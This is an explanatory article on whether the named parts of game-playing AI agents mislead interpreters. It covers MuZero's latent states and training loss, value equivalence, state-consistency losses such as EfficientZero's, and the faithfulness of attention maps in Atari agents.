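# When the named parts of game-playing AI agents misled interpreters: MuZero's latent states and attention maps

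## What an agent's parts are called and what their names suggest

MuZero, a program that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2019, plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games without a copy of their rules. One component, the dynamics network, takes the place of the rules. Given a position and a possible move, it computes what comes next in the program's own numerical code. People commonly describe this as imagining future boards. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), MuZero plans by "unrolling the learned dynamics to simulate future states".

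In the same year, another group at DeepMind built an agent for Atari games around an attention layer, a component that gives every region of the screen a weight. Laid over the screen, the weights show up as a few bright patches, and it is natural to read these as the places where the agent is looking. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) encouraged that reading by stating that the attention output allows "direct observation of the information used by the agent to select its actions".

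In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained of "wishful mnemonics", which the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's defines as names for what a programmer would like the code to do rather than what it does. His example was a researcher who labels the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. In a passage reprinted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), he wrote that such a researcher is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the complaint and recommends terms tied to capacities that a system has been shown to have.

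"Dynamics network" and "attention map" are much milder names than UNDERSTAND. Each correctly describes a calculation. The dynamics network produces a next state from a current one, and the attention layer weights some regions above others. If either name misleads readers, it is because they assume it means more than that.

### Agents, rewards and Atari games

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. At each step the agent receives an observation (a board, a screen image), chooses an action and collects a reward, which is a number, such as the points scored. The agent's policy is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each situation. The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it follows its policy. In Go the only reward comes at the end, for winning or losing, so the value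 is a forecast of the result. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) also distinguishes the observation from the true state of the game, since an agent may see only part of it. A single frame of Pong, for example, shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.

Both agents compute their policies and values with neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the coefficients in that arithmetic until the outputs are close to their targets. Between input and output, the network represents the situation as an array of numbers called the latent state (several MuZero papers use "hidden state"). Nobody assigns a meaning to the individual numbers, so a component's name is often the only thing about it that a person can read.

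The Atari games come from the Atari 2600, a home console with 128 bytes of working memory, and agents play them through a software package called the Arcade Learning Environment. MuZero and the attention agent both trained on 57 of them. The games are useful here because a researcher can know the exact state of the game and can change it, for instance by moving a wall or a ball, to see what the agent does. Researchers have no comparable record of the agent's own workings against which to check an explanation. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that without a known correct answer an explanation can be "plausible, confident, and wrong with no way to tell". They therefore rebuilt the console in software that works with the usual explanation methods, so that researchers can try those methods on a machine whose mechanism they already know.

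### How MuZero searches

MuZero consists of three networks. The encoder, *h*, turns an observation into a latent state. The dynamics network, *g*, takes a latent state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction network, *f*, takes a latent state and returns a policy and a value. MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, searched ahead in much the same way but used a simulator with the real rules to compute the result of each move. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the source of the search's model as the key difference between the two.

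The search method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations by running many short simulations. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) divides each simulation into selection, expansion and backup. Suppose a one-player game has two moves, A and B, values between 0 and 1, and no points before the end. The prediction network has given A a prior probability of 0.6 and B one of 0.4. Of the four simulations run so far, three went through A, with a mean value of 0.50, and one went through B, with a value of 0.40. In selection, the search adds to each move's mean a bonus that favours moves with a high prior and few visits. The bonus here is 1.25 × prior × √4 ÷ (1 + visits), leaving out a logarithmic term that is negligible in so small a tree. A gets 0.50 + 0.375 = 0.875 and B gets 0.40 + 0.50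 = 0.90, so the fifth simulation goes through B. In expansion, the dynamics network takes the latent state stored after B and an untried follow-up move, and returns a new latent state, from which the prediction network computes a value of, say, 0.80. In backup, the search adds this value to B's record, which raises B's mean to (0.40 + 0.80) ÷ 2 = 0.60 over two visits. MuZero runs 800 such simulations for each move in a board game and 50 in Atari, then picks its real move with probabilities based on the visit counts.

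Only the root of this tree comes from the real game. Every node below it is a latent state that the dynamics network computed from another latent state. Applying the network repeatedly like this is called unrolling. Inside the tree, nothing checks whether a move is legal, and the search can continue past the end of the game. It would be odd for a person to imagine a chess game this way, which suggests that "imagining future boards" may be a loose description.

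### Attention as a weighted average

The attention agent first reduces the screen to a grid of 27 by 20 cells, each with a list of numbers computed from the picture. Each of the agent's four attention heads then gives every cell a weight and outputs the weighted average of the cells' lists. A head's weights are never negative and sum to one. If the cell over the ball has a weight of 0.9, its numbers dominate the average and the other 539 cells share the remaining 0.1. Mott and colleagues call the attention layer a bottleneck because the part of the agent that picks the action receives no other information about the current screen. An attention map is a head's grid of weights, enlarged to the size of the screen.

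### Four claims in one name

Someone who hears that an agent has a "dynamics network" or an "attention map" can easily come away believing several things at once:

1. The designers trained the component for the job in its name.
2. The component contains the information that the job calls for.
3. That information is accurate.
4. The agent's choices depend on it.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) added a decoder network to MuZero and trained the whole system to redraw the game screen from its latent states. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the redrawn screens had no ball. Despite the training, either the latent state did not contain the ball or it held the ball in a form that the decoder could not recover. The second explanation is plausible, since the agent still averaged about 359 points and could hardly have done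 so with no trace of the ball. The ball was probably missing from the redrawn screens because it fills only a handful of the 9,216 pixels in the resized frame, so leaving it out adds very little to the average error.

The same experiments showed that a latent state can contain information about the board without being fully accurate. In Go and Gomoku (five in a row on a 15 by 15 board), the decoder still drew a recognisable board after the dynamics network had run for 20 steps without a new observation, but some of the stones were blurred or wrong.

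The clearest case of a part that can be accurate without affecting an agent's choices is MuZero's dynamics network when the program hardly searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran the trained program on Atari with a single simulation per move, so it chose moves from the policy alone, and it still played well. Its moves would have been the same even if the dynamics network had been perfect. The network had mattered during training, because the policy learned from the results of searches that used it. A milder case comes from *LeWorldModel* (2026), which presents a newer model that also plans in latent states. On a navigation task, small networks trained to read physical quantities off its latent states did at least as well as they did on a rival's, but the model planned worse, so good information in the latent states does not guarantee that an agent uses it well.

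Only the claim about dependence requires an intervention, in which a researcher changes the information and checks whether the behaviour changes with it. The standard example is a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello from a list of the moves so far. Researchers first showed that they could read the board from the network's internal state. Then they edited that state, leaving the list unchanged, and checked whether the predicted moves shifted to fit the altered board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats a systematic shift as strong evidence that the network uses the board it encodes. Nobody had trained the network to represent a board, so a component did a job that no designer had given it.

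Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, applied the same two steps to models that simulate Breakout and Pong. Object positions were readable, and shifting the latent states changed the models' predictions in a correlated way. This supports the view that the predictions depend on the encoded positions, but whether an agent's choice of action also depends on them would need a separate test.

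### Faithful, plausible, built-in, post-hoc

Most of the standard terms for the gap between what a map seems to show and what drives the agent come from research on language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define an explanation as plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and as faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model actually reached its output. They illustrate the difference with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users find highlighted content words more sensible, so they trust those answers more and make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system works.

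A heat map of an agent playing the Atari game Breakout may light up around a gap in the bricks, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim for the gap. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) tested this reading by moving the gap sideways. If the reading were right, the bright region should have kept its pattern, but it did not.

Their map was post-hoc, meaning that an added method computed it after training. One such method blurs a small patch of the screen, records how much the policy changes, and repeats this across the image. An attention map is built-in, because the agent itself produces the weights when choosing an action. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts earlier work by this distinction. "Built-in" is a weaker term than Saulières's "intrinsic", which applies to policies that a person can follow from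 start to finish, such as a list of rules. An attention agent's weights can be inspected, but the networks before and after them remain opaque.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a built-in explanation cannot be assumed to be faithful. They write that inherent interpretability "is a claim until proven otherwise", and use attention as their example. They also reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because people who find a map sensible have measured its plausibility. Since any explanation simplifies and so will fail somewhere, they would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, than whether it is faithful. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure this. Different tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still lists validation as an open problem.

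### Who promised what

Designers of attention agents have mostly made strong claims about interpretability. *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network* (2015) offered a view of the screen regions the agent focuses on "when making decisions", though it claimed only "some degree of interpretability". *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concluded from example frames that the attention mask marks the area contributing to the action. In *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, Pham and Cangelosi (2025) found that Mott and colleagues' maps were displaced from the objects on screen and hard to read in most games, and proposed a design whose masks they call fully interpretable. They acknowledged that interpretability has no standard benchmark and judged the masks by eye. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, this tests only plausibility.

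Mott and colleagues wrote that building attention into the agent gives "more assurance" that the attended regions cause its actions, but also that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story". They backed the first claim with experiments. Others have often read such maps less carefully. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used attention or saliency maps as evidence. The papers treated the bright regions as the agent's focus in all 46 claims and reported further experiments for only three.

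The 2019 MuZero paper states that the latent state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it", so a reader who accepted this had no reason to expect a readable board. In the public announcement, *MuZero*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) likewise explain that the program models only what matters for its decisions, much as a person needs to know that an umbrella keeps off the rain and not where each drop will fall. But they also use McDermott's example word, "understand", in the phrase "understand what happens when it takes a certain action". Guei and colleagues, who later measured the dynamics network's errors, introduce it as a network that "learns the rules". Showing that a component misled someone therefore requires, in each case, finding a person who held a definite belief about it and a test that contradicted that belief.

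## What MuZero's training requires of its latent states

Many readers believe that a latent state several moves deep in MuZero's search represents the board several moves ahead. MuZero's designers could have trained the program to make that true. We can check whether they did by following one position through the program and seeing which quantities the training compares.

### From a position to a training example

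For an Atari game, the encoder takes the last 32 screen images, each 96 by 96 pixels, and the 32 actions that led to them. It turns these into a latent state, a 6 by 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell. For Go, it takes the last eight board positions, and the latent state keeps the board's 19 by 19 layout, again with 256 numbers at each point. For chess, it takes 100 past positions, because some draws depend on the history of the game.

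The dynamics network receives a grid of this shape plus an extra layer that marks the move. In Go, that layer is all zeros except for a 1 where the stone goes. The network returns a new grid of the same shape. A Go latent state therefore has one cell, containing 256 numbers, for every point on the board. This layout doesn't determine what the numbers mean, although it makes the grid easy to read as a board.

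For the current position, the tree search combines the policies and values of many latent states into an improved policy, based on the visit counts, and an improved value. MuZero then makes its move. In board games it plays both sides, using a copy of the networks that it refreshes every 1,000 training steps. The program stores each game's observations, moves and rewards together with the search results. For the board games, Schrittwieser and colleagues kept the most recent million games for training.

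A training example starts from one position in a stored game. The encoder turns the observations up to that moment into a latent state. The dynamics network then runs five times, each time with the next move MuZero made in that game. This gives six latent states, one from the encoder and five from the dynamics network, and the prediction network computes a policy and a value for each. Training adjusts all three networks together to bring their outputs closer to what the stored game contains for those six moments.

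The stored game also contains the five later boards, but the networks do not receive them in this exercise. Those boards affect training only indirectly, because the searches that produced the targets started from them. In the simplified training code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the loss function takes one observation per sequence, a list of actions, and targets for reward, value and policy, but no later observations.

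### The loss, term by term

The loss is the number that training tries to make small. For a position at time *t*, with *k* counting the unrolled steps from 0 to 5, it is

loss = Σₖ [ ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rₖ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vₖ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pₖ) ] + c‖θ‖²

Inside the brackets, each term compares a target from the stored game, written first, with an output of the networks.

The reward term, ℓʳ, compares the points MuZero scored on a step with the points the dynamics network predicted. It matters only from *k* = 1, since no move has happened at *k* = 0. The designers left it out for board games, which have no points before the end.

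The value term, ℓᵛ, compares the predicted value with a target *z*. In board games, *z* is the final result, scored 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the prediction network gives a value of 0.6 three steps into the unrolling and the player it refers to goes on to win, the term is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Atari games can last half an hour, so *z* is instead the sum of the points from the next ten steps and the search's estimate of the points that will follow. A point counts for 0.3% less with each step of delay.

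The policy term, ℓᵖ, compares the prediction network's policy with the search's. Suppose the search made 80% of its visits to one move and 20% to another. Under cross-entropy, the usual measure, a prediction of 50% for each move gives a loss of 0.69, while a prediction of 80% and 20% gives the lowest possible loss, 0.50.

In the last term, θ stands for all the adjustable coefficients of the three networks. The term adds up their squares and multiplies the sum by a small constant *c*, which discourages large coefficients. It does not directly constrain the latent states, because θ does not include them.

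In Go, the training signal consists of who won and how the search divided its visits. MuZero's loss has no term that compares a latent state with a board. A designer could add a decoder *d* and a term such as ‖d(sₖ) − oₜ₊ₖ‖², which compares the decoded latent state with the real observation. The loss also has no state-consistency term, such as ‖sₖ − h(o₁, …, oₜ₊ₖ)‖², which would compare the unrolled latent state with the encoder's latent state for the same moment. MuZero does rescale each latent state so that its numbers run from 0 to 1, but this limits only their range.

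In 2019, Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote that MuZero's latent state does not have to hold enough information to reconstruct the observation, or to "match the unknown, true state". They wrote that the agent can instead "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". The idea that the latent states were boards came from interpreters.

Their reading could still be largely right. The winner of a Go game depends on nearly every stone, so a network that predicts winners well probably has to encode much of the board. Only experiments can show whether it does, because the loss doesn't determine this.

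### Two boards with one latent state

A small game shows how much a latent state can differ from the board without harming planning. A token starts on square 0 of a strip of five squares, numbered −2 to 2, and moves one square left or right each turn. Reaching square 2 earns one point, reaching −2 earns nothing, and either ends the game. Each turn of delay reduces the point's value by a tenth. A stone beside the strip is black in half of the games and white in the other half, but it has no effect on the game.

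Suppose the encoder outputs only the number of the token's square. Boards with the token on 0 then have the same latent state, 0, whether the stone is black or white. The dynamics network adds 1 for a move to the right, subtracts 1 for a move to the left, and predicts a reward of 1 on arrival at square 2. With best play, square 1 is worth 1, square 0 is worth 0.9 and square −1 is worth 0.81. A search from latent state 0 values a move to the right at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and a move to the left at 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so it selects the move to the right, which is correct for both boards. The reward and value errors are zero for any number of unrolled steps, and the policy term is at its minimum.

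Suppose a researcher trains a decoder to recover the stone's colour. Its input is 0 for both boards. If it always answers "black", it is wrong in half of the games. If black is coded as 0 and white as 1, and the decoder minimises squared error, its best answer is 0.5. That would mean a grey stone, which never occurs, and the squared error is 0.25 every time. Planning is still perfect, but a larger decoder or longer training would not help recover the colour, because the latent state does not contain it.

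### Value equivalence

The strip model is good enough for planning because it is value equivalent. The 2019 MuZero paper used the term "value equivalence" informally, for models whose imagined sequences of moves earn the same total reward as real ones. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defined it precisely.

A model here consists of a rule for rewards, *r*, and a rule for what state comes next. Let π be a policy and let *v* be any function that assigns a number to each state. The Bellman operator Tπ takes *v* and returns a new function:

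Tπ[v](s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ·v(S′) ]

*A* is the action that π selects in state *s*, *S′* is the next state, γ is the discount for delay (0.9 in the strip game) and E is the average over chance. The Bellman operator adds the immediate reward to the discounted number for the next state. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if their Bellman operators give the same result for every π in Π and every *v* in V.

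The strip model passes this test as long as the policies in Π ignore the stone and V contains only functions of the token's square. It fails if V also contains a function that is 1 when the stone is white and 0 when it is black. In the real game, looking one step ahead from square 0 gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for this function with a white stone and 0 with a black one. The model does not keep the stone's colour, so it must return the same number for both.

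In general, adding policies to Π or functions to V leaves fewer models that qualify, and Grimm and colleagues worked out how quickly. In a game with 10 states and 4 actions, the table of transition probabilities has 360 numbers that are free to vary. Requiring equivalence for four independent policies and five independent functions leaves at most 200 degrees of freedom. With ten independent functions instead of five, none remain, and only the true transitions qualify.

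So calling a model "value equivalent" is incomplete without naming the policies and the functions. The definition also takes the states as given, whereas MuZero learns its own. Grimm and colleagues left open whether value equivalence can guide the choice of states. They classed MuZero among the programs that apply their principle, but called this a conjecture that ignores many important details. The definition requires exact equality, which trained networks reach only approximately.

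### Which policies the guarantee covers

In *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues removed the need to choose functions. Repeatedly applying a policy's Bellman operator to any starting function converges to the policy's value function. They therefore call a model proper value equivalent for a set of policies if each policy has the same value in the model as in the real environment, from every state. The strip model meets this condition for every policy that ignores the stone, but not for one that moves right when the stone is black and left when it is white. From square 0, that policy is worth 0.9 with a black stone and 0 with a white one, and a model without the colour cannot give both values. In general, though, many different models can meet the condition even when the set contains every policy.

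"Proper Value Equivalence" illustrates this with a model of Four Rooms, a grid that an agent walks through one square at a time. The model was trained to be proper value equivalent for all policies. In paths plotted through the model, the agent often moved diagonally, which the real grid forbids, but the illegal moves balanced out so that the values stayed correct. Anyone who watched these paths would conclude that the model had the rules wrong, yet a planner could use it with no loss in performance.

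If a model is proper value equivalent for all deterministic policies (those that always pick the same action in the same state), then the best policy in the model is also the best in reality. This may fail if even one such policy is left out, because that policy might be the best and the model might estimate its value wrongly. MuZero's training covers far fewer policies. Grimm and colleagues showed that a low MuZero loss limits the error for one policy, the one that generated the games, using a simplified version of the loss and an assumption about how smoothly value errors vary. They then added value targets from stored past policies to MuZero's training and got a small improvement in the median score over 57 Atari games. Later experiments confirmed that MuZero's model estimates the values of unfamiliar policies less accurately.

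*Minimal Value-Equivalent Partial Models for Scalable and Robust Planning* (2023) avoids the problem by defining its value-equivalent partial models so that their optimal policies are also optimal in the true environment. Planning with such a model therefore loses no value, but the difficulty is then in finding one.

In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved that when models include chance, the one with the lowest possible loss is not always correct. If a move is equally likely to lead to a won position (value 1) or a lost one (value 0), a correct model predicts each outcome half the time. But when training compares one sampled prediction with one real outcome, the two disagree half the time, and the squared error averages 0.5. A model that always predicts a state worth 0.5 has an average squared error of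 only 0.25, so training favours it over the correct model.

MuZero's dynamics network is deterministic, so the same latent state and move always give the same result. Voelcker and colleagues found no such fault in the loss for deterministic models. They also proved that these models can predict one-step values correctly even when the environment involves chance, although models that included chance still performed better in some of their experiments. The deterministic solution is odd to interpret, because the correct latent state after the move in the example is worth 0.5, and neither of the two positions that can follow is worth that. Go, chess and shogi have no moves with chance outcomes.

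### A difference that costs nothing

The strip game also shows that the encoder and the dynamics network can produce different latent states for the same board position. Suppose the latent state has a second number, which the encoder always sets to 0 and the dynamics network always sets to 1, and which no later computation uses. (This example leaves out MuZero's rescaling of latent states.) When the token moves from square 0 to square 1, the dynamics network produces (1, 1), while the encoder, given the real board after that move, produces (1, 0). These two latent states are as far apart as those of two neighbouring squares. The policy, the value and all later rewards are still the same, so the reward, value and policy terms do not change, however many steps the training unrolls. The penalty on coefficients may pull the dynamics network's 1 towards 0 because it favours small coefficients,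 but it does not compare the two networks' outputs.

This can make a decoder's output misleading. Suppose a researcher trains a decoder only on the encoder's latent states, where the second number is always 0. A decoder that draws the token on the square given by "first number plus twice the second" is then correct for every real board. But given the unrolled state (1, 1), it draws the token on square 3, which does not exist. This looks like a serious error in the agent's model, but the agent's plan is correct and the error is in the decoder.

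A mismatch can also arise in numbers that the networks do use. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a MuZero-style method on a classic engineering problem, steering a noisy linear system at the lowest cost. The cost depends on the latent state only through its squared length, so rotating the state doesn't change the cost. If the encoder gives (3, 4) and the dynamics network gives (5, 0) for the same moment, both imply a cost of 25, and training on one step ahead doesn't penalize the mismatch. If the next step then halves the first number and leaves the second unchanged, the costs become 18.25 and 6.25, and a loss that covers two steps ahead reflects the difference.

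Tian and colleagues call this coordinate misalignment, and they corrected it by fitting a conversion between the two sets of coordinates. They write that MuZero avoids the problem by predicting several steps ahead, though their analysis covers only the one-step method. If they are right, training MuZero over five unrolled steps pushes its encoder and dynamics network towards the same coordinates for any information that later steps use. Unrolling for more steps does not align numbers in the latent state that no step uses. Researchers have since measured differences between encoded and unrolled latent states in trained MuZero networks.

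### Why designers accept this

The argument for value equivalence is that a network has limited capacity, and any capacity it uses to predict the background of a screen is unavailable for predicting which move wins. Schrittwieser and colleagues criticized earlier models that reconstructed the screen or predicted their own future latent states for using most of their capacity on "potentially irrelevant detail".

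Grimm and colleagues tested the argument by training models of limited capacity either to predict the next state as accurately as possible or to be value equivalent, and then planning with them. In Four Rooms and in Catch, a simple game about catching a falling object, the value-equivalent models led to better play at every capacity tested, and the advantage was especially large when capacity was low. Grimm and colleagues also proved that training for accurate next states can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when the network can represent one.

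MuZero's results in Go are good evidence that the approach works at scale. Its search matched that of AlphaZero, which uses the real rules, even at about 100 times the thinking time used in training. In the 2020 announcement, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported that increasing the time per move from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds raised MuZero's strength by more than 1,000 Elo points, roughly the gap between a strong amateur and the best professional. A model whose predictions were badly wrong deep in the search could hardly have gained so much from searching longer. In Atari, longer search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the model was less accurate there. Neither result establishes whether the latent states contain a representation of the board.

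The approach also has drawbacks. A whole screen gives a network far more information per step than a single cost or score, and Tian and colleagues found that learning from costs alone requires more data than standard methods that learn from observations. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, adds that reconstructing observations can help when a task depends on geometry. Kim also points out that a latent state can be good enough for choosing actions and still lack the information needed to reconstruct a picture, while one that predicts observations well can lack distinctions that matter for choosing actions. Researchers therefore have to test for both abilities separately.

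*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a value-aware model as a "task-relevant misspecification", meaning that it predicts values correctly even where it gets observations wrong. Such a model is specific to its task. If the designer of the strip game added a bonus for moving left when the stone is white, the old latent state would be useless for earning it, and search could not help until the encoder was retrained.

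## Whether imagined and observed states share one representation

MuZero can compute a position's latent state in advance with the dynamics network or from the real observation with the encoder. State consistency is how closely these two states agree. MuZero's loss does not enforce this agreement, so only measurements on trained networks can show how much the states differ.

### Different codes with the same content

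Scholz, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Internal State Representations through Self-Supervision*, imagined an encoder that uses only the first half of the numbers in a latent state and a dynamics network that uses only the second half. Suppose a car is at position 0.3 and moves at speed 0.6. The encoder gives (0.3, 0.6, 0, 0) and the dynamics network gives (0, 0, 0.3, 0.6). The two latent states look nothing alike, but both contain the car's position and speed. A prediction network that adds the two halves together computes the same value from both, and a decoder that does the same draws the car correctly from both. As in the strip game, a decoder that learned only from the encoder's latent states could go wrong. It might ignore the second half and draw the unrolled car at position 0.

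So latent states can be inconsistent and still be decodable and good for planning. They can also be consistent but lack information. In the strip game, both networks can encode the token's square identically but omit the stone's colour, so a decoder cannot recover it. The prediction network must also give identical latent states the same value, but that value can be wrong.

Researchers measure consistency by squared distance or by cosine similarity. The squared distance between the car's two latent states is 0.9. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two latent states. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, as the car's are. For example, (0.3, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 1, although the second is twice as long.

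### Two paths through the latent space

In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained small MuZero agents on two standard control problems and plotted their latent states. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns reward at every step. In MountainCar, it drives a car too weak to climb straight out of a valley, so it has to rock back and forth. The reward carries no useful information until the car first reaches the goal. Each latent state had only four or eight numbers, compared with more than 9,000 in the original Atari agent. They reduced each state to three numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most.

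A state in MountainCar consists of the car's position and velocity, so all the states fit on a flat grid. De Vries and colleagues passed the whole grid through a trained encoder. It came out as a curved sheet, stretched in some places and compressed in others, but still recognisable, even though the encoder had not been trained to preserve it. States with low values lay towards one end of the sheet and states with high values towards the other, and some states that are neighbours on the grid were far apart. De Vries and colleagues argue that the latent space separates these neighbours because the car cannot move directly from one to the other. That may be right, but MountainCar has one starting region and one goal, so states that are a few moves apart usually have similar values. An encoder that arranged states by value alone could produce much the same layout.

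De Vries and colleagues then took a successful run and drew it as two paths. For the first, they passed every real observation through the encoder. For the second, they encoded only the first observation and unrolled the dynamics network with the same actions. The paths would have overlapped if the latent states were consistent, but the unrolled path ran through a completely different region. They saw this repeatedly across experiments and training runs.

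The evidence consists of plots, with no measured distance, but the gap they show is real because projecting points onto fewer dimensions can hide a distance between them but cannot create one. The plots don't show whether a simple conversion would turn one path into the other. Tian and colleagues could convert their rotated codes this way, and they proved that a MuZero-style method that estimates the conversion from data finds a nearly optimal controller. A method that fits the dynamics directly to the encoder's latent states also finds one. If the gap in MountainCar is of this kind, the two networks represent the same information about the car and differ only in how they encode it.

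### Two losses to close the gap

De Vries and colleagues proposed adding the two kinds of term that MuZero's loss lacks, summed over the unrolled steps. With *sₖ* again for the latent state after *k* steps, they are

contrastive loss = Σₖ ‖h(oₜ₊ₖ) − sₖ‖²

decoding loss = Σₖ ‖oₜ₊ₖ − d(sₖ)‖²

Either one is multiplied by a weight, ω, and added to the total loss. The contrastive loss directly penalises differences between the unrolled and encoded states. (The name is loose because contrastive losses usually also push apart the codes of different things, and this one has no such term.) If both networks always output the same constant, the loss is zero but the latent states are useless. To prevent this, De Vries and colleagues treated the encoder's output for each later observation as a fixed target, so that the loss only moves the unrolled state towards the encoded one.

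The decoding loss requires only that a decoder can recover the real observation from the unrolled state, which the two halves in the car example would allow. It does not compare the unrolled state with the encoder's later latent states. In MountainCar it still brought the paths closer together, though the contrastive loss brought them much closer.

In CartPole, neither loss reliably improved MuZero's success rate. De Vries and colleagues counted an agent as successful if it reached the maximum score of 500 in all ten test games. Ordinary MuZero succeeded about 75% of the time, while an AlphaZero agent with a perfect model of the environment succeeded consistently. With the added losses, performance dipped at the middle of the three weights tested, 0.1, for no clear reason. In MountainCar, over ten training runs, both losses sped up learning, especially the contrastive one, but all the agents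 ended up equally good. They suspect that the results differ because CartPole's frequent rewards already give the networks plenty to learn from, whereas in MountainCar the extra loss provides a signal before any useful reward arrives.

### Driving without looking

Diverging paths in a plot might suggest that the dynamics network no longer tracks the car's state. De Vries and colleagues tested this by giving the agent a real observation only once every several steps. In between, the agent had to plan from latent states that its own dynamics network had unrolled.

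All the MuZero agents, including those without an added loss, still solved MountainCar when they received only one observation every 10 steps, although their training had unrolled the dynamics network for only three. The unrolled latent states therefore contained enough information about the car to choose good actions, even though they lay far from the encoder's. This is the best evidence in the paper that a gap between the two sets of latent states need not be an error in the model. But MountainCar is an easy test, because a driver can get out of the valley by always accelerating in the direction the car is already moving. A latent state that kept little more than that direction might be enough.

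With longer gaps, performance fell for every agent but one. The agent with a four-number latent state and the contrastive loss kept solving the problem with up to 200 steps between observations. Games in this experiment lasted at most 200 steps, so at that setting it played the whole game from its first observation. Consistency is a plausible explanation, because if unrolled states stay where the encoder would have put them, the networks keep receiving familiar inputs. But the agent with the same loss and an eight-number latent state did not do the same, and the blindfold results come from a single training run per agent. De Vries and colleagues report that MuZero's performance varied strongly from run to run.

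Scholz and colleagues had a related reason to expect trouble from inconsistent states. A search can easily go beyond the five steps that MuZero unrolls in training, and the networks have not been trained on the representations that the dynamics network produces at that depth. They hypothesized that depth would matter less if every step used the encoder's representation, but left the test to later work. The blindfolded agents show that, on at least one easy task, ordinary MuZero can work somewhat beyond its training depth.

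### Why later agents adopted the loss

Scholz and colleagues turned to consistency because MuZero had learned poorly when they trained a robot to grasp objects, and an older method without a model had done better. They added a consistency loss and a reconstruction loss (the same idea as the decoding loss) and tested them on CartPole and on LunarLander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft and loses 100 points if it crashes.

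| Agent | CartPole | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 281 | −35 |
| with consistency loss | 296 | 32 |
| with reconstruction loss | 376 | 43 |
| with both | 411 | 100 |

These are mean scores at the end of training, over 32 runs for CartPole and 25 for LunarLander. The standard deviations are between 93 and 175 points, so the consistency loss on its own made no clear difference in CartPole. Reconstruction helped more. Scholz and colleagues say they did not check whether the consistency loss had made the latent states more consistent. Their results therefore show that the loss can improve play, but not that greater consistency caused the improvement.

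The loss became widely known through EfficientZero, a version of MuZero designed to learn from little data. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained it on 26 Atari games with about two hours of play in each. They argued that with so little experience, rewards, values and policies are too sparse and noisy to train a dynamics network. The encoder's latent state for the next screen is a much richer target, because it contains over 2,000 numbers and is available at every step.

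EfficientZero's loss differs from that of de Vries and colleagues in what it compares. For each of five unrolled steps, it is

consistency loss = −cos( P₂(P₁(sₖ)), P₁(h(oₜ₊ₖ)) )

where P₁ and P₂ are small extra networks and cos is cosine similarity. The design comes from SimSiam, a method for learning from unlabelled images, and again the encoder's side is a fixed target. Both latent states go through P₁, which turns their 2,304 numbers into 1,024. Any difference that P₁ discards costs nothing, and neither does a difference in length after the projection. A low loss is thus weaker evidence of agreement than a small distance between the latent states themselves.

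The consistency loss greatly improved play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, EfficientZero averaged 1.943, with a median of 1.090. Without the consistency loss, the average fell to 0.881 and the median to 0.340, a bigger drop than removing either of the agent's two other innovations caused. Scores fell in 21 of the 26 games. In Pong, where a perfect score is 21, the agent's score fell from 20.1 to −1.5, while in Alien it did slightly better without the loss. Ye and colleagues knew of the mixed results in CartPole and MountainCar. They attributed the contrast to the size of the observations, which are a few numbers in those problems and whole screens in Atari.

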